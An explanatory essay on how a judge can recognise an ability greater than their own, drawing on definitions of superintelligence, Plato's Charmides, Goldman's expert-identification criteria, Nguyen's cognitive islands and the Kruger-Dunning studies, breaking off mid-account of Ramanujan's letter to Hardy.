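# Recognising superintelligence: how to test for an ability greater than one's own

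## What recognising a greater ability means

Recognising superintelligence is the problem of telling whether another mind is more capable than one's own. The same problem arises whenever people examine, hire or appoint someone who may surpass them. For example, a mathematics teacher may have to examine a new pupil who already knows more than the teacher does. The pupil hands in twelve pages of answers, and the teacher can follow only nine. The other three may be mathematics beyond the teacher's understanding or confident nonsense, and the teacher has to give a mark without knowing which.

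The judge is the person, panel or machine that assesses an ability, and the candidate is the person or system being assessed.

### Superhuman and superintelligent

A candidate is superhuman at a stated task if it does that task better than the best humans, whatever its ability at other tasks. Calling it superintelligent is a much larger claim. In his 2014 book on the subject, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes human beings at cognitive work "in virtually all domains of interest".

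Chess programs beat every human at chess but fall well short of superintelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) recounts that Bostrom classed them with pocket calculators and bat sonar, which outdo people in one narrow domain. It adds that even the cleverest chess program could not find its way to city hall. Wilks (2019) explains that the definition must specify many domains because computers have long outperformed people at single tasks such as arithmetic. For the same reason, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) excludes AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

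The definition also leaves open which humans the candidate has to exceed. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) names "the best human brains in practically every field". It does not count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences, because they are not intellects and do many things worse than one person does. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Genewein and colleagues describe a superintelligence that would reliably outperform even tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. By either standard, showing that a candidate beats its judge falls far short of showing that it is superintelligent.

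### Four things a judge might establish

"Is this candidate more capable than I am?" can be a request for any of four facts:

- that the candidate is better than the judge;
- how much better the candidate is;
- that one particular answer is right;
- that the ability is general, so that it extends across many kinds of task.

Suppose a teacher gives a pupil five equations that the teacher has failed to solve for years. The pupil solves all five overnight, and the teacher checks each solution by putting the numbers back into the equation. The teacher now knows that the pupil is better at such equations, but not how much better, because a slightly stronger pupil and a vastly stronger one could both have solved all five. The teacher also cannot infer that the pupil's long proof about a sixth equation is sound, or that the pupil can do geometry.

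A judge who knows the distance between their own ability and a candidate's also knows which of them is ahead. But judges often learn a distance from somebody else, and it may compare the candidate with other people instead of with the judge. If an examining board tells a school that a pupil scored 40 points more than any earlier pupil, a teacher who never sat that paper and never sees the pupil's answers knows only how far the pupil is ahead of earlier pupils. The teacher still doesn't know whether the pupil is ahead of the teacher, whether any given answer was right, or how the pupil would do in another subject.

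A teacher can know that a pupil's answer is right without knowing anything else about the pupil's ability. If the pupil writes that 8,051 is 83 times 97, the teacher can confirm it by multiplying. But the pupil may have guessed or seen the number before, and the teacher could have found the factors too with a little patience. A teacher can also know that a pupil's ability is broad without having any reason to think it exceeds the teacher's own in any subject, for example when colleagues report steady, middling marks in Latin, chemistry, music and history.

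Of these facts, the two most easily confused are that the candidate is better and that a particular answer is right. Chess programs are so strong that one, Komodo, beat the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura in November 2020 while playing two pawns short. Yet *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* presents a position in which White has extra pieces that can accomplish nothing, and Black can hold the draw by moving the king about for the rest of the game. A human sees this quickly, but the program Stockfish rated White as clearly winning until the moves were played. Stockfish would still be a good bet to win a match, even though its evaluation of that position was wrong.

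People sometimes rank a candidate above themselves without judging its general ability. In *Comparing Human Ability with Generative AI*, an interview study of journalism and communication students, one student had spent two and a half hours on a news story and then watched an AI system produce three versions within seconds, with orderly paragraphs and a complete opening. The student conceded that the system was better at standard news writing. The students judged differently when the work depended on knowledge of a community or of relationships that nobody could fully put into a prompt. Their judgement that the system was better applied to one kind of writing and rested on fairly explicit criteria, such as speed and completeness.

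It is disputed whether the question "how much better?" has an answer for intelligence in general. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine someone who lists every type of task, gives each a weight and combines a candidate's results into one score. The score might be 3.56, but another choice of weights, about as plausible, would give a very different figure. They conclude that any single scale of general intelligence is arbitrary. They apply the same reasoning to generality, arguing that although a high IQ score may go with wider abilities in humans, a judge cannot assume the same correlation in a machine.

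Genewein and colleagues work with a single continuum of ability. They ground it informally in the Legg-Hutter score, which is an agent's average performance across all computable tasks (roughly, every task that a computer program could set), with more weight on the simpler ones. They don't offer the score as a test anybody could run. A working judge still has to pick a finite set of tasks and decide how much weight to give each, so the disagreement over a single continuum matters less in practice than it might seem to. It is far easier to say how much better one agent is than another on one stated task, such as chess.

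### Ability and performance

A mark records a pupil's performance on one test on one day, but the teacher wants to know the pupil's ability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a definition from the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, under which a system has a capability to do something if and only if it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". A single performance may therefore not reflect ability, because the pupil may not have tried or may not reliably get the same result.

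Requiring reliability helps avoid mistaking luck for ability. A pupil who guesses has a one in four chance of getting a four-option question right, so one right answer is weak evidence. The chance of guessing ten in a row correctly is one in 4^10, or about one in a million, so a teacher who sees ten right answers in a row can dismiss luck. The condition about trying prevents the teacher from underestimating a pupil. A pupil who is bored or would rather not stand out may hand in a poor paper, and that low mark doesn't show the limit of what the pupil can do.

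Failures can also come from the test. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a false-belief test only because she misunderstands the wording of the question. The test is meant to check whether she understands that other people can believe untrue things. A language model may likewise be unable to answer in the required format, even though the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers show that it has the ability being tested. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against reading too much into even a bizarre mistake. Humans fall for optical illusions, and nobody takes this as proof that they lack general intelligence.

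Repeated success at a task is good evidence of ability at that task when luck could hardly explain the success. Failure is weaker evidence against that ability until the judge has some reason to believe that the candidate understood the task and tried.

### Producing, checking and ranking

Producing an answer means finding it, while checking one means deciding whether an answer somebody else has proposed is right. A teacher who looks for the factors of 8,051 by dividing by each prime number in turn reaches 83 at the twenty-third attempt. A teacher who already has the pupil's answer only needs to multiply 83 by 97. With much longer numbers, the search becomes unmanageable, but the multiplication can still be done.

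A judge can rank two answers without knowing whether either is right. Suppose one pupil estimates the distance to the Moon at 400,000 kilometres and another at 4 million. A teacher who remembers only that light travels at about 300,000 kilometres a second and takes a little over a second to cover the distance can tell that the smaller estimate is better, without knowing the exact figure. A judge may also be able to check answers but not rank them. The teacher might confirm every line of two sound proofs without knowing which contains the deeper thought.

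### The only-an-equal argument

If checking and ranking need less than producing does, a judge may be able to test a superior. There is an old argument that they never need less. It runs as follows:

1. To test for a quality, a judge must tell answers that show it from answers that do not.
2. Telling them apart requires being able to produce such answers.
3. The judge cannot produce them.
4. So the judge cannot test for the quality.

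The only-an-equal argument holds that only someone with an ability can judge it in others. Plato had a version of it, and Aristotle sets out another in the third book of the *Politics*, as an objection to letting ordinary citizens elect magistrates and call them to account. According to the objection, only someone who could have healed a patient can judge whether a doctor did it well, so physicians should answer to physicians, and people who know geometry should choose the geometer.

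On his blog, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson replies to a critic who likens superintelligence to a miracle or a perpetual motion machine, but who allows that one could "even recognize it" on seeing it. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who allows this needs to explain which premise is false. Premise 3 is hard to dispute because it describes the situation. The teacher could have written nine of the pupil's twelve pages, and the argument concerns the other three. The false premise is therefore more likely to be 1 or 2.

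An everyday example from mathematics supports the argument. A beginner might be given two proofs of the same theorem. Both read smoothly, but one divides both sides of an equation by *a* − *b* where *a* and *b* might be equal, and division by zero would invalidate the proof. To catch the error, the beginner has to know to check whether the divisor could be zero, which is also part of knowing how to write proofs. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) appeals to the same dependence of recognition on ability when it argues that a society without mathematicians would have fewer people able to recognise an incomplete proof or a profound result.

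People can judge the results of a skill they lack. Someone who cannot cook can still tell a good meal from a bad one. Aristotle thought that a guest judges a feast better than the cook does, and that a pilot judges a rudder better than the carpenter who made it.

To reject premise 2, a critic has to find a judge who reliably tells good answers from bad ones but could not have come up with the good ones. The diner seems to be such a judge, and one example is enough to refute the premise as a claim about every quality. But a defender can concede that the premise fails for meals and still apply the argument to proofs, because a meal's quality depends largely on whether people enjoy eating it, while a proof's validity doesn't depend on whether it pleases readers. So the critic needs an example from the domain in dispute, and a reason to think the judge is reliable other than the judge's own confidence.

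Generative adversarial networks, which Hernández-Orallo (2020) describes, are a possible example from machines. One model generates objects, such as pictures, and a second model judges whether each object is real or generated. The judging model generates no pictures itself, but it learns from real examples. A teacher whose pupil has gone past every known textbook has no such examples.

A critic could also replace premise 2 with the weaker claim that checking an answer takes only some of the knowledge needed to produce it. Besides the ordinary practitioner and the master physician, Aristotle mentions the intelligent person who has studied medicine without practising it, and says that people trust this person's judgement as much as a professor's. Similarly, after a term of lessons the beginner might notice the division by zero but still be unable to find a proof. With the weaker premise, the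 conclusion no longer follows, and the question becomes how much knowledge is needed to check different kinds of answers.

The defender has to use the word "able" in one sense throughout. Given unlimited time, anyone who can check factors can also produce them by trying every number in turn, so in that sense premise 2 is true of factoring and premise 3 is false. The argument needs a sense of "able" that limits time and effort. Under such a limit, the teacher may be able to check the factors with one multiplication but not to find them by searching.

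Premise 1 looks safer, because a test that ignores the quality of the answers hardly seems to be a test. A defender can say that counting a doctor's recovered patients or a chess player's wins, without examining the treatments or the moves, still sorts good treatments or moves from bad ones, though only after the results are in. The dispute then returns to premise 2. A critic who wants to reject premise 1 outright must describe evidence about the candidate that does not depend on the quality of the answers, such as other people's word, and give a reason to trust it. If the reason is that those people can tell good answers from bad, the critic has only moved the problem to another judge.

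## The argument that only an expert can recognise an expert

### Plato's doctor and the impostor

An early version of the only-an-equal argument concerns a doctor. Plato, in the *Charmides*, has Socrates question Critias, an Athenian aristocrat who has defined temperance, or wisdom, as knowledge of knowledge. Critias expects anyone with this knowledge to be able to tell people who know things from people who only claim to. Socrates imagines a man who has it but has never learned medicine, and who meets someone claiming to be a doctor. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

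1. People learn about health from medicine, about harmony from music and about building from the builder's art. Nobody learns about any of these from knowledge of knowledge.
2. So the man can tell that someone knows something, but not what that person knows.
3. Medicine differs from other kinds of knowledge in its subject, which is health and disease. Anyone who wants to test a doctor as a doctor must therefore ask about health and disease.
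4. The examiner must then decide whether what the doctor says is true and whether what the doctor does is right.
5. Nobody can decide this without knowing medicine.
6. So the man cannot tell a doctor from an impostor, unless he happens to be a doctor too.

The impostor may know a great deal about subjects other than medicine. If the impostor is a brilliant orator, the man will detect knowledge in both the orator and the doctor, but he won't be able to tell which of them should treat a fever.

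Step 5 is the easiest to attack, because an observer can count recovered patients without knowing any medicine. A defender of the argument can reply that many patients recover without treatment. The observer can allow for this by comparing the doctor's patients with similar people who saw no doctor, which takes time and careful counting more than medical knowledge.

The argument also divides people into doctors and everybody else, without allowing for degrees of expertise. Step 5 requires the examiner to know medicine, but not as much as the doctor does, so a village doctor could examine a great physician. The claim that only an equal can judge requires a further premise, that the examiner must have all the knowledge behind each thing the physician says. The mathematics teacher is in the village doctor's position and can examine the pupil on some pages but not on others.

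Scholars disagree about how far Socrates accepts his own conclusion. Plato has him state it conditionally, as what follows if wisdom is only knowledge of knowledge, so it may count against Critias's definition more than against anyone's ability to recognise doctors. Henry (2023) goes further in *Socrates the Expert*, arguing that Socrates is himself an expert in recognising experts, with a procedure that follows from a view of what expertise is. If Henry is right, Socrates could hardly believe that only doctors can recognise doctors. This reading would also explain why Socrates went about Athens questioning people who claimed knowledge that he said he lacked.

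Socrates at first agrees with Critias that the missing ability would be a great advantage. People who could recognise knowledge in others would hand work over to those who had it and stop making mistakes. He then tells Critias that no such ability has been found anywhere. Later he says they were wrong to agree even about the advantage, because he doubts that doing everything expertly would be enough to make people happy.

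### A layperson between two experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman turned Plato's question into a practical one in *Experts* (2001). Two people who both claim expertise contradict each other, and a layperson, such as a juror hearing rival expert witnesses, has to decide which to believe. The layperson has no time to become an expert and no opinions on the subject worth relying on. The layperson therefore cannot judge the experts as scientists judge one another, by checking how often a colleague's views match their own.

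Another philosopher, John Hardwig, had concluded that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind, because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman accepts that laypeople usually lack those reasons, but replies that they may still have their own reasons for thinking the expert has good ones. For example, a patient who cannot follow a surgeon's explanation may know how the surgeon's last fifty patients fared.

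He divides what experts say into esoteric and exoteric statements. An esoteric statement belongs to the expert's field, and the layperson cannot tell from personal knowledge whether it is true. An exoteric statement is one the layperson can check. Some esoteric statements use vocabulary the layperson doesn't understand, while others are clear but still impossible for the layperson to assess. For example, "This mole will be harmless for the next ten years" is easy to understand, but most people have no idea whether it is true.

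Most of an expert's argument consists of esoteric statements, so Goldman looks for evidence elsewhere. He lists five sources:

- the arguments the rivals offer for their own views and against each other's;
- agreement from other people who claim expertise;
- appraisals of the rivals by others who know the field, including formal credentials;
- the rivals' interests and biases;
- the rivals' track records.

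Goldman had in mind a world with many experts, where a layperson who doubts one can consult others. There would be no other experts to consult about the first candidate to surpass every human in some field. Even the best human specialists would be laypeople on the part of its work that goes beyond human knowledge, and the question is which of the five sources would still help them.

### Agreement and credentials

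Agreement looks like the natural place to start, since most people would trust a doctor whom ten other doctors supported. Goldman uses probability to work out when such support counts. Suppose that an expert, X, accepts 90 per cent of the true claims of a certain kind and 30 per cent of the false ones. On learning that X accepts a claim, a layperson should multiply the odds that it is true by 0.9/0.3, which is three. If a second expert, Y, accepts the claim as well, the layperson should multiply the odds again, by

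P(Y accepts it, given that X does and it is true) / P(Y accepts it, given that X does and it is false).

If Y is a disciple who believes whatever X believes, Y is certain to agree with X whether X is right or wrong. Both probabilities are then 1, so their ratio is 1 and Y's support adds nothing, and neither would the support of a thousand more disciples. The ratio is also 1 if Y agrees with X 80 per cent of the time whether X is right or wrong. But if Y agrees 80 per cent of the time when X is right and 40 per cent of the time when X is wrong, the ratio is 2, and Y's support doubles the odds that X is right.

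Now let X be the candidate and Y a human specialist. The ratio depends on whether the specialist is more likely to accept the candidate's answer if it is true than if it is false, not on whether the specialist could have found it. Specialists' agreement is therefore good evidence on work they can follow, but on work they cannot follow they are guessing or deferring, and the ratio drops to 1. It may fall below 1 if specialists find true claims that are far ahead of the field more absurd than plausible false ones. A second copy of the same machine cannot replace the specialists, because it would probably repeat the original's mistakes.

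Agreement can support a candidate that surpasses all the specialists only if people can tell whether an answer is good when they could not have produced it themselves. The argument that only an equal can recognise an expert denies that they can, so agreement cannot be used to answer it.

In *Experts*, a later chapter with the same main title as Goldman's paper, the philosopher Thomas Grundmann points out that relying on agreement is also circular. The agreement that counts is agreement among experts, so a layperson must already know who the experts are. Grundmann proposes starting from science as an institution. When science works properly, it admits people with training or talent, makes them compete openly and rewards critical thinking, so a layperson can treat its members as at least minimally expert and follow the consensus among them. The layperson should withdraw this trust on learning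 that a field has shut out dissent, as Soviet biology did under Trofim Lysenko.

This is sensible advice for choosing between a climate scientist and a sceptic with little support in the field. But it would count against the first candidate to surpass every human, because the people it surpasses are the ones who form the consensus. If the candidate is right and they are wrong, it will at first be alone in its view, and hard to tell from a crank by this standard.

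Credentials have a similar limit. Goldman treats them as a form of agreement, because examiners certify trainees who have mastered the methods and accept the facts that the examiners consider fundamental. A medical board could certify that a candidate knows everything the board knows, but not that the candidate knows more. Even humans can keep a credential after losing the ability it certified. Grundmann mentions a famous virologist who later denied that a virus causes AIDS.

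### Arguments, teaching and interests

To learn from an argument directly, a layperson has to judge its premises and how well they support the conclusion, but only an expert can judge most of the premises. Goldman thinks a layperson can also learn indirectly, by watching a debate. Suppose one expert answers every piece of evidence the other offers, while the other never has an answer in return. The layperson cannot tell whether the answers are correct. But Goldman counts the pattern as some evidence, though not conclusive, that the first expert knows more, because that would be a good explanation of it.

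A judge could use this kind of evidence on a candidate that surpasses every human, because its opponent in the debate can be weaker than it is. If the candidate answers every objection from the world's best cardiologists, and they cannot answer its objections to them, it may know more cardiology than they do, or it may just be better at debating. Goldman himself warns that well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. Grundmann gives dialectical performance hardly any weight, since a quack may debate as well as a competent expert, or better. The objection is especially serious for a candidate with broad abilities, because it may also argue better than any human. The cardiologists would then lose the debate even on points where they were right.

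The philosopher Scott LaBarge has suggested that real experts can be recognised by their ability to teach what they know, a test that isn't on Goldman's list. This is attractive for a superior candidate, since a judge it had taught well enough could check its work. Grundmann objects that if successful teaching means that the pupils gain real knowledge, a layperson cannot tell whether it has happened. If it only means that the pupils believe they have learned something and can teach it themselves, the test would also count astrologers and alchemists as experts, since they taught successfully in this sense for centuries.

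A reader who knows no oncology can still use evidence about the interests of those who test cancer drugs. Goldman cites a study by Friedberg and colleagues of published research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies that nonprofit organisations had sponsored, 38 per cent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those that drug companies had sponsored. But as Grundmann notes, such evidence can only lower trust. Bias is a reason to doubt an expert, but many impartial people know nothing about cancer drugs. A judge could therefore use a candidate's interests to discount what it says, but not to establish that it surpasses anyone. If the candidate is very unfamiliar, the judge may also have little idea what its interests are.

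### The eclipse

Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five sources, but at first they seem unavailable. To count an expert's past successes, a layperson has to know which past answers were right, and those answers were esoteric.

His solution is that a statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. His example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun on 22 April 2130 in Santa Fe, New Mexico. An ordinary person in the year 2000 could only guess whether it was true, but on the day itself anyone in Santa Fe will be able to find out by going outside. Laypeople can therefore confirm a prediction that someone made a century earlier. If the same person made many such predictions and they kept coming true, laypeople could infer that this person had some special information or method, even if they never learned what it was.

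Non-experts can judge repairs in the same way. Someone who doesn't know how to fix an air conditioner can still tell whether the room is getting cooler after the engineer has left. Goldman adds that luck is often an implausible explanation, because many of these questions have a huge number of possible answers. For example, a doctor who picks a drug that works has chosen it from tens of thousands.

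The eclipse example undermines premise 3 of the only-an-equal argument, which says that the judge cannot produce the answers. The crowd could not have predicted the eclipse, but on the day it can produce the answer by looking up, just as someone who has watched a repair succeed can say afterwards what fixed the machine. A defender can therefore keep premise 2 by insisting that, at any given moment, people can recognise only the answers they could produce at that moment. The defender then has to give up premise 3, which was true when the candidate made the prediction but is no longer true when the judge assesses it. The judge can still test the candidate's ability, because that ability lay in having the answer before the event.

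A track record is the only one of the five sources that can give positive evidence of knowledge in the field without relying on other experts or on the candidate's skill in debate. It can even help a judge assess a candidate who offers no arguments. Grundmann gives the example of the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who found correct solutions to many complex problems without having proofs of them. A judge would have rated him poorly on his arguments alone, but highly after seeing which of his results other people later proved.

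A track record shows that a candidate gives right answers, but not how the candidate gets them. Grundmann imagines Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but has a friend, Andrew, a world-famous mathematician who instantly answers anything Max asks. Max's record would be as good as Andrew's, but Grundmann denies that Max is an expert, because Max cannot reason from mathematical evidence himself. A judge who only wants right answers can still rely on Max as long as he can reach Andrew. To find out whether the ability is Max's own, the judge needs a record from conditions in which Max cannot contact anyone.

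Many fields also give laypeople few predictions to check. Grundmann says that biology, history, politics, mathematics and philosophy are not predictive in the way astrophysics is. Even in the predictive sciences, many confirmations happen in laboratories and mean nothing to an outsider. Grundmann concludes that track records are reliable in particular cases but not generally useful. Goldman admits that a juror cannot go out and collect the witnesses' track records.

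Goldman argues that once laypeople have verified some experts by their records, they can infer that the people those experts trained are probably competent too, and can ask the verified experts to rate others. This helps laypeople assess many human experts whose records they haven't verified. If the verified expert is a candidate that surpasses everyone, the judge would be asking it to rate its peers and successors. A good record of predicting eclipses may not show that it would rate other predictors honestly.

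### Fields with no outside test

In some fields, outsiders cannot do what the crowd in Santa Fe does. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field a cognitive island if only experts in it can evaluate other experts in it. A field is an island if it has no test of expertise that a non-expert can use and is not linked to another field that has such a test.

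The second condition matters because laypeople can test many experts only indirectly, through a connection to something they can test themselves. Few people can assess a specialist in the mathematics of vibration, but engineers use that mathematics to design bridges, and anyone can see whether a bridge is still standing. Goldman's method concerns statements that turn out to be true, but Nguyen also counts watching an axe-thrower hit a target or an inventor's machine start up as a test.

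Nguyen suggests morality and aesthetics as plausible examples of islands. Suppose someone claims to be wiser about right and wrong than anybody else, and advises a city to abolish inheritance. The city follows the advice, and twenty years later its citizens can measure incomes, savings and family disputes. But they still have to decide whether the result is just, which is the question they wanted the expert to answer.

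The philosopher Michael Cholbi had already raised a version of this difficulty, which he called the credentials problem. People who are not moral experts need a way to identify those who are, but they lack the moral knowledge to check anyone's credentials. Moral experts could check them but have little need for the advice. Nguyen strengthens Cholbi's case with Julia Driver's observation that an aura of intelligence is a poor guide to moral expertise, so people cannot solve the problem by choosing the cleverest adviser. By the same reasoning, surpassing every human at physics and medicine would not show that a candidate was a good judge of right and wrong.

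Nguyen thinks Cholbi's conclusion follows only for complete novices. Other non-experts, including those just short of expertise, have some moral sense and can use it to find someone whose moral sense is better.

But using partial knowledge on an island risks what Nguyen calls a runaway echo chamber. A reader of poetry with slightly sentimental taste who wants to improve might look for a critic whose judgements seem sound, and pick one who praises sentimental poems. After a year of that critic's guidance, the reader's taste is more sentimental, so the next critic they choose is worse, and nothing outside corrects the mistake. A reader with slightly good taste might improve by the same steps, and the process would feel the same to both readers. In astronomy, a student who picked the wrong teacher would sooner or later find out, because an eclipse the teacher predicted would fail to happen.

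### Whether using the evidence takes expertise

Even away from the islands, Goldman's five sources may be harder to use than they look. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that laypeople cannot use them in the way Goldman wants, because using them properly takes the expertise that laypeople lack. If he is right, a version of Plato's conclusion returns, because only an expert can use the evidence that is supposed to identify experts.

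Agreement among experts is one of his clearest cases. Under Goldman's ratio, the layperson should discount experts who merely follow one another. But scientists constantly have to rely on one another. A biologist accepts evolutionary theory partly on trust, and a scientist in a large team usually cannot repeat a co-author's work. Some of this reliance is healthy and some may be excessive, and the right amount differs between fields. Climate sceptics say that climate scientists suffer from groupthink. To check this, a layperson would need climate scientists' own knowledge of how much deference is normal in their field.

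Levy also sees problems with judging experts by their track records. A driver can tell that new brake pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. To learn whether a mechanic replaces pads too often, the driver would need to randomly assign many drivers to mechanics and compare the bills. In public disputes, people may not even agree on what happened. Researchers have linked the 2008 recession to at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America and to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in rich countries, but other research suggests that total mortality tends to fall in a recession. Laypeople can hardly judge economists by how many people a past recession killed if specialists cannot settle the number.

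Levy compares a layperson who tries to settle a dispute between experts with an epistemic trespasser, an expert who passes judgement in somebody else's field. Philosophers generally regard trespassers as unreliable, and the layperson has even less to go on. In Levy's view, people use Goldman's criteria only to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts a university trusts the people it gives degrees to, and someone who trusts a rival institution trusts its graduates instead. Both are using the criteria correctly, so the criteria cannot show which of them trusts the right people. Levy would rather change people's surroundings than instruct them individually, so that the signs of trustworthiness they already respond to match reliability more closely.

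The best reply starts from two points that Levy concedes. He allows that judging between rival answers arguably takes less expertise than working one out from scratch, whereas the argument that only an equal can judge requires it to take as much. He also grants that some track records are plain for anyone to see, but he answers that disputes with plain records don't last, so the record did not help in any dispute that is still going on.

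That may well be right about climate change and lockdowns, but it reflects which disputes remain unsettled. A judge facing a new candidate can instead choose questions whose answers will become obvious, write down in advance what will count as success, and wait. Levy's objection still holds where nobody can agree on what success would be, as with the recession, and it also holds on Nguyen's islands.

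The brake pads are also less of a problem than they seem. Assigning drivers at random and comparing the results takes money, organisation and some statistics, but it doesn't require being a better mechanic than the mechanic. Levy could rightly answer that most drivers would then have to trust the statisticians. But the statisticians' task hardly gets harder as the mechanic gets better. They could run the same comparison on an apprentice or on the best mechanic who ever lived, without knowing how either decides when a brake pad is worn out. This is close to what Critias hoped for, a way to test other people's knowledge without sharing it, although it works only where somebody can see whether the brakes failed.

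## How greater ability looks from below

Anyone can assess a mechanic of any skill by counting how often the brakes they repair fail. But most people judging ability have no such results to count, so they rely on how the work looks to them. Several writers claim that these impressions reliably show how far someone is below the judge's own level, but not how far above it.

### Grades above one's own

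The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made this claim in a series of blog posts in 2008. In *The Level Above Mine*, he wrote about people who had mastered their fields more fully than he had mastered his, such as the physicist E. T. Jaynes. He thought he could tell that they were above him, but found it hard to tell how far. A follow-up post, *Above-Average AI Scientists*, describes a man who wanted to work on making AI safe and could not see that he had no hope of contributing. The man said that if someone with a master's degree in chemistry wasn't clever enough, Yudkowsky would struggle to find anybody. Yudkowsky comments that it is hard to distinguish the levels above one's own. There are levels above even the best person in the world, though nobody has reached them yet. Yudkowsky asks whether the best physicist in ancient Greece could have imagined Newton.

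Paul Graham's *Beating the Averages* (2001) explains the difficulty with Blub, an imaginary programming language of middling power. A Blub programmer can tell when a language is weaker, because it lacks a feature he uses every day, but a more powerful language looks to him about as good as Blub, with some odd extras. He plans his programs in Blub, so he has never missed what Blub cannot do. Graham himself, as a schoolboy, wrote in a version of Basic that did not let a procedure call itself (recursion), and he didn't miss the feature.

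A teacher who sets twenty problems and can solve only twelve of them has the same trouble. Ann solves five of the twelve and Ben solves nine, so the teacher can see how far behind each one is. Cara and Dev both solve all twelve. On the other eight, Cara gets three right and Dev gets all eight, but the teacher cannot follow either student's work, so the two look equally good. If the teacher could check those eight answers, even without being able to find them, Dev's lead would be obvious. The asymmetry therefore applies to work that a judge can neither produce nor check.

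Graham's customers didn't understand his code or care what language it was in, but they could see that his software worked well. He and a partner wrote most of Viaweb, their online-shop software, in Lisp, which he considers the most powerful language. Viaweb had about 70 shops at the end of 1996 and 1,070 when Yahoo bought it eighteen months later. One company's success is weak evidence that Lisp is the best language, since its founders may just have been better programmers than their rivals.

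Graham's argument is less useful for settling a dispute between programmers. An enthusiast for a bad language could use it to dismiss every critic as a Blub programmer who can't recognise a more powerful language. The language could seem merely weird to a critic whether it was better than Blub or only stranger.

### Students marking their classmates

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested whether weak performers recognise strong ones. They gave 84 Cornell University students a 20-question grammar test. On average, the 17 students in the bottom quarter scored at the 10th percentile but believed their grammar was at the 67th. They thought they had answered 12.9 questions correctly, when they had answered 9.2.

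Four to six weeks later, the researchers invited back the bottom quarter and the 19 students in the top quarter. Each student received five classmates' completed tests and estimated how many questions each classmate had got right. The five tests had the same average and spread as the whole class's, and the researchers told the students so. The weak students therefore saw mostly better tests than their own.

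For each student, the researchers then correlated the five estimates with the five true scores. A correlation of 1 means the estimates rose exactly in step with the scores, and 0 means there was no linear relation. The strong students averaged 0.66 and the weak students 0.37. The weak students' estimates were also off by about three and a half questions per paper, compared with just under two for the strong students.

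Everyone then looked at their own test again and re-estimated their rank. The strong students raised their estimate from about the 70th percentile to the 80th, closer to the true figure of 89. They had apparently assumed that their classmates knew as much as they did, and seeing the papers corrected this. Seeing better answers did not help the weak students judge their rank. Their estimate rose from about the 61st percentile to the 65th, which was in the wrong direction, though the change was small enough to be chance.

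This is fairly weak evidence about how people judge those more able than themselves. The groups were small, and the difference between their correlations was barely statistically significant. The weak students also had some idea of who was better, since their correlation was 0.37 rather than zero. Most importantly, the weak students were mostly judging people better than themselves, while the strong students were mostly judging people worse, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the judge's own skill from the effect of judging upward or downward. To do that, researchers need to compare how well the same people pick out those above them and those below them.

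Dunning and the psychologist Jeremy Cone later made a comparison of this kind. Their participants were better at identifying the worst performers than the best. Dunning and Cone called this problem the Cassandra quandary, after the prophetess in Greek myth whose true predictions nobody believed. A likely reason is that people treat an answer that differs from their own as a mistake. This works well for judging a candidate who knows much less than the judge, but a candidate who knows more will differ from the judge on exactly the questions that the judge got wrong.

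People do sometimes notice excellence. Rogers and Feller, in *Discouraged by Peer Excellence*, found that students who had assessed excellent essays by their peers were more likely to quit than students who had assessed weaker ones. The researchers think the excellent essays changed what the students believed about their peers, and so about how they compared. The students could hardly have been discouraged by quality they hadn't noticed, but they seem to have mistaken exceptional essays for typical ones. They may have found it easier to recognise a good essay than a correct answer about grammar, because a reader can enjoy an essay without knowing how to write one.

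### The statistical objections

Most criticism of Kruger and Dunning concerns their more famous claim, that weak performers overrate themselves because they lack the skill to see their own mistakes. Critics argue that the same pattern can appear without that cause.

If everyone in a class guessed their own rank at random, the average guess in each quarter of the class would be the 50th percentile. The bottom quarter, whose true average is 12.5, would overrate itself by 37.5 points, and the top quarter, at 87.5, would underrate itself by the same amount. A graph of these results would look much like Kruger and Dunning's, even though the weak students know no less about themselves than the strong ones do. The blog post *The Dunning-Kruger Effect is Autocorrelation* makes an objection of this kind. A student's error is the guess minus the true score, so comparing errors with true scores partly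 compares the scores with themselves.

Moore and Small (2007) offer a different explanation, that people know more about themselves than about others. Someone who knows they did unusually badly can reasonably assume that other people's results were less extreme. A student who found a test very hard might also guess that most of the class found it hard, and so place their own paper near the middle. This could explain mistakes about rank, but not why Kruger and Dunning's weakest students overestimated their number of correct answers by nearly four, since that estimate doesn't involve anyone else.

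*Why the Unskilled Are Unaware* defends the original account, though not independently, since Dunning and Kruger wrote it with Ehrlinger, Johnson and others. It reports that poor performers still overrated themselves in real-world settings and when they had an incentive to be accurate. A combined analysis of several studies traced the overrating to people's ignorance of their own errors, not to mistaken beliefs about their peers.

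Researchers still dispute how much of the famous graph is a statistical artefact, but their objections hardly affect the marking experiment, because students there estimated other people's scores and their own scores were not part of the measured error. The main reasons for caution are that the experiment was small and that it mixes the effects of skill and direction.

### A letter, a rook and a stone

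When the gap is large, the better candidate's work may baffle the judge, as the stronger languages baffled the Blub programmer. Three famous cases show that baffling answers can have very different outcomes.

In January 1913, Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk in Madras with no degree, wrote to G. H. Hardy, a leading mathematician at Cambridge. He enclosed about 120 results, nearly all without proofs. According to most biographers, he had already approached two other Cambridge mathematicians, H. F. Baker and E. W. Hobson, and neither had helped him.

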